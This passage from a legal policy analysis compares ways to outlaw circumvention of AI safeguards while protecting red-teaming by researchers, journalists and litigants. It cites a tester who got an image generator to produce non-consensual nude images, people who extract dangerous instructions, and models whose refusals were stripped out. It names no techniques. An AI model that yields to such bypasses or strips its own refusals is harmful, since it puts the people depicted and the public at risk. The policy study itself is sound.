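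Boucher, in *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, describes what happened when he tested a major image generator without the company's permission. He found that it would reliably produce nude images of people without their consent, against the company's own rules. The company offered no private way to report the problem, so he published it. After a journalist reproduced the result, the company suspended his account without explanation or appeal. A second journalist found the fault was still there. Boucher then stopped testing because he feared that opening a new account would expose him to a claim under American digital-lock law. The Copyright Office later took a more reassuring view of new accounts, but he had already given up the work. His account is unusually direct evidence that legal uncertainty ended a useful investigation, though it is only one person's, he wrote it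 to support an exemption, and he doesn't name the company.

The research version would have helped Boucher only partly. It doesn't let developers veto a study, but it requires notice, and he had nobody to notify. A law could fix that by requiring every developer to publish an address for such notices and by treating a notice sent there as enough.

Advance notice is a harder problem when a test depends on surprise. A developer that knew CNN was about to test its chatbot with teenagers' accounts could tighten the filters for a month. OpenAI could have changed its models before the Times finished collecting examples. It could also have closed the account, which the exception would not prevent. Letting researchers give notice after the test, but before publication, would protect the result and still give the developer time to repair a dangerous weakness. Canadian law already has a similar rule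 for security flaws in programs.

It is also uncertain whether the work of journalists and litigants counts as "research". The Times was doing research by the Supreme Court of Canada's generous standard for fair dealing. But the court was interpreting a user's right, and judges might read an exception to a public safety law more narrowly.

Better wording could remove some of the doubt. Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) contains a definition drafted for the failed American exemption. It covers good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs", which would include what the academic, the journalist and the copyright owner are each testing for. The definition also requires the tester to use what she learns primarily to promote the trustworthiness of the AI system. A newspaper that wants damages would struggle to meet this condition,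 even if its lawsuit led the developer to fix the fault.

Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies should not have "sole discretion" to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, as they did under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests protecting the accounts of people who follow published testing rules and shielding them from lawsuits, with a decision afterwards on whether they complied. This suits an academic who has records of what she did, but is harder on a freelance journalist, who would have to pay a lawyer to prove that he had followed the rules.

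A tester's funding can also complicate the question of good faith. According to OpenAI's page on the Times lawsuit, plaintiffs in the litigation withdrew a study in October 2026 after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing that. A test can be accurate even if one side in a lawsuit pays for it, so a sensible exception would still cover such testers but require them to disclose the funding.

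Licensing moves the decision from the developer to a regulator. It works well for the copyright owner, who could hire a licensed tester without warning the company. A licence could also require secure storage of dangerous results, which would be hard to enforce under a general exception. But the California report points out that thousands of people are willing to evaluate AI systems, far more than companies employ or hire to do it. A regulator would probably license a few hundred, mostly at firms and universities. People like Boucher, who find a fault by using a product, would have to report it to a licence holder, who might not have time to look at it.

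The objection is more basic for journalists. A reporter who needed a government licence to test a chatbot would need the government's approval to investigate an industry it might be trying to attract. He could hire a licensed tester, but a tester whose living depended on the regulator might turn down a story that criticised the regulator.

### What each version would still catch

The ban's targets include people who seek help with an attack, sell bypass software, or make sexual images of a real person without consent. A plain copy of digital-lock law would cover all of them. It would give the developer a right to sue, but the threat of damages is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

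Adding Canada's criminal offence would do little to prevent violence. The offence was designed for piracy businesses and is limited to commercial purposes, so it could cover the seller but not a lone attacker who wanted only instructions. To cover the attacker, a legislature would have to drop the commercial condition, and under the plain copy that would also make the nurse a criminal.

The intent version could carry a serious penalty without that result. It would cover the attacker if prosecutors could prove his plan, and the image maker where making the image is a crime or a civil wrong. It would not cover a teenager who extracts dangerous instructions out of curiosity and posts them for others to find, unless he meant to help them do harm. Nor would it cover a seller who avoids learning what his customers want. A legislature could narrow the second gap by punishing suppliers who know that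 most of their customers are wrongdoers, or who deliberately avoid finding out.

The research version covers nearly everything that the plain copy covers. A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but he would have to show that he had informed the developer, and few people planning a crime would do that first. Requiring notice is therefore quite a good way to separate honest testers from dishonest ones, although it hampers testers who need surprise. If the law allowed notice after the test, it would need a short deadline. Otherwise, a suspect could wait to send notice until he learned that the police were interested in him.

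The licence version is the easiest to enforce, because the police or the developer only have to check whether a person has a licence. It also does the most to keep bypass tools out of general circulation. Its weakness as a safety measure is that fewer people will look for faults, so attackers may find some first.

All four versions have a gap that comes from the Canadian law. Someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and publishes the result may have circumvented a safeguard by altering his own copy. But the safeguard is already gone when other people download the altered model, so they circumvent nothing, and the model is arguably not a tool for circumvention. The lock ban doesn't have to cover the distribution of unlocked films, because that infringes copyright. Many open-weight models, however, are licensed for copying and sharing, so their developers would have no such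 copyright claim. A legislature that wanted to stop the spread of altered models would need a separate rule on distributing them, and section 41.1 has no such rule to copy.
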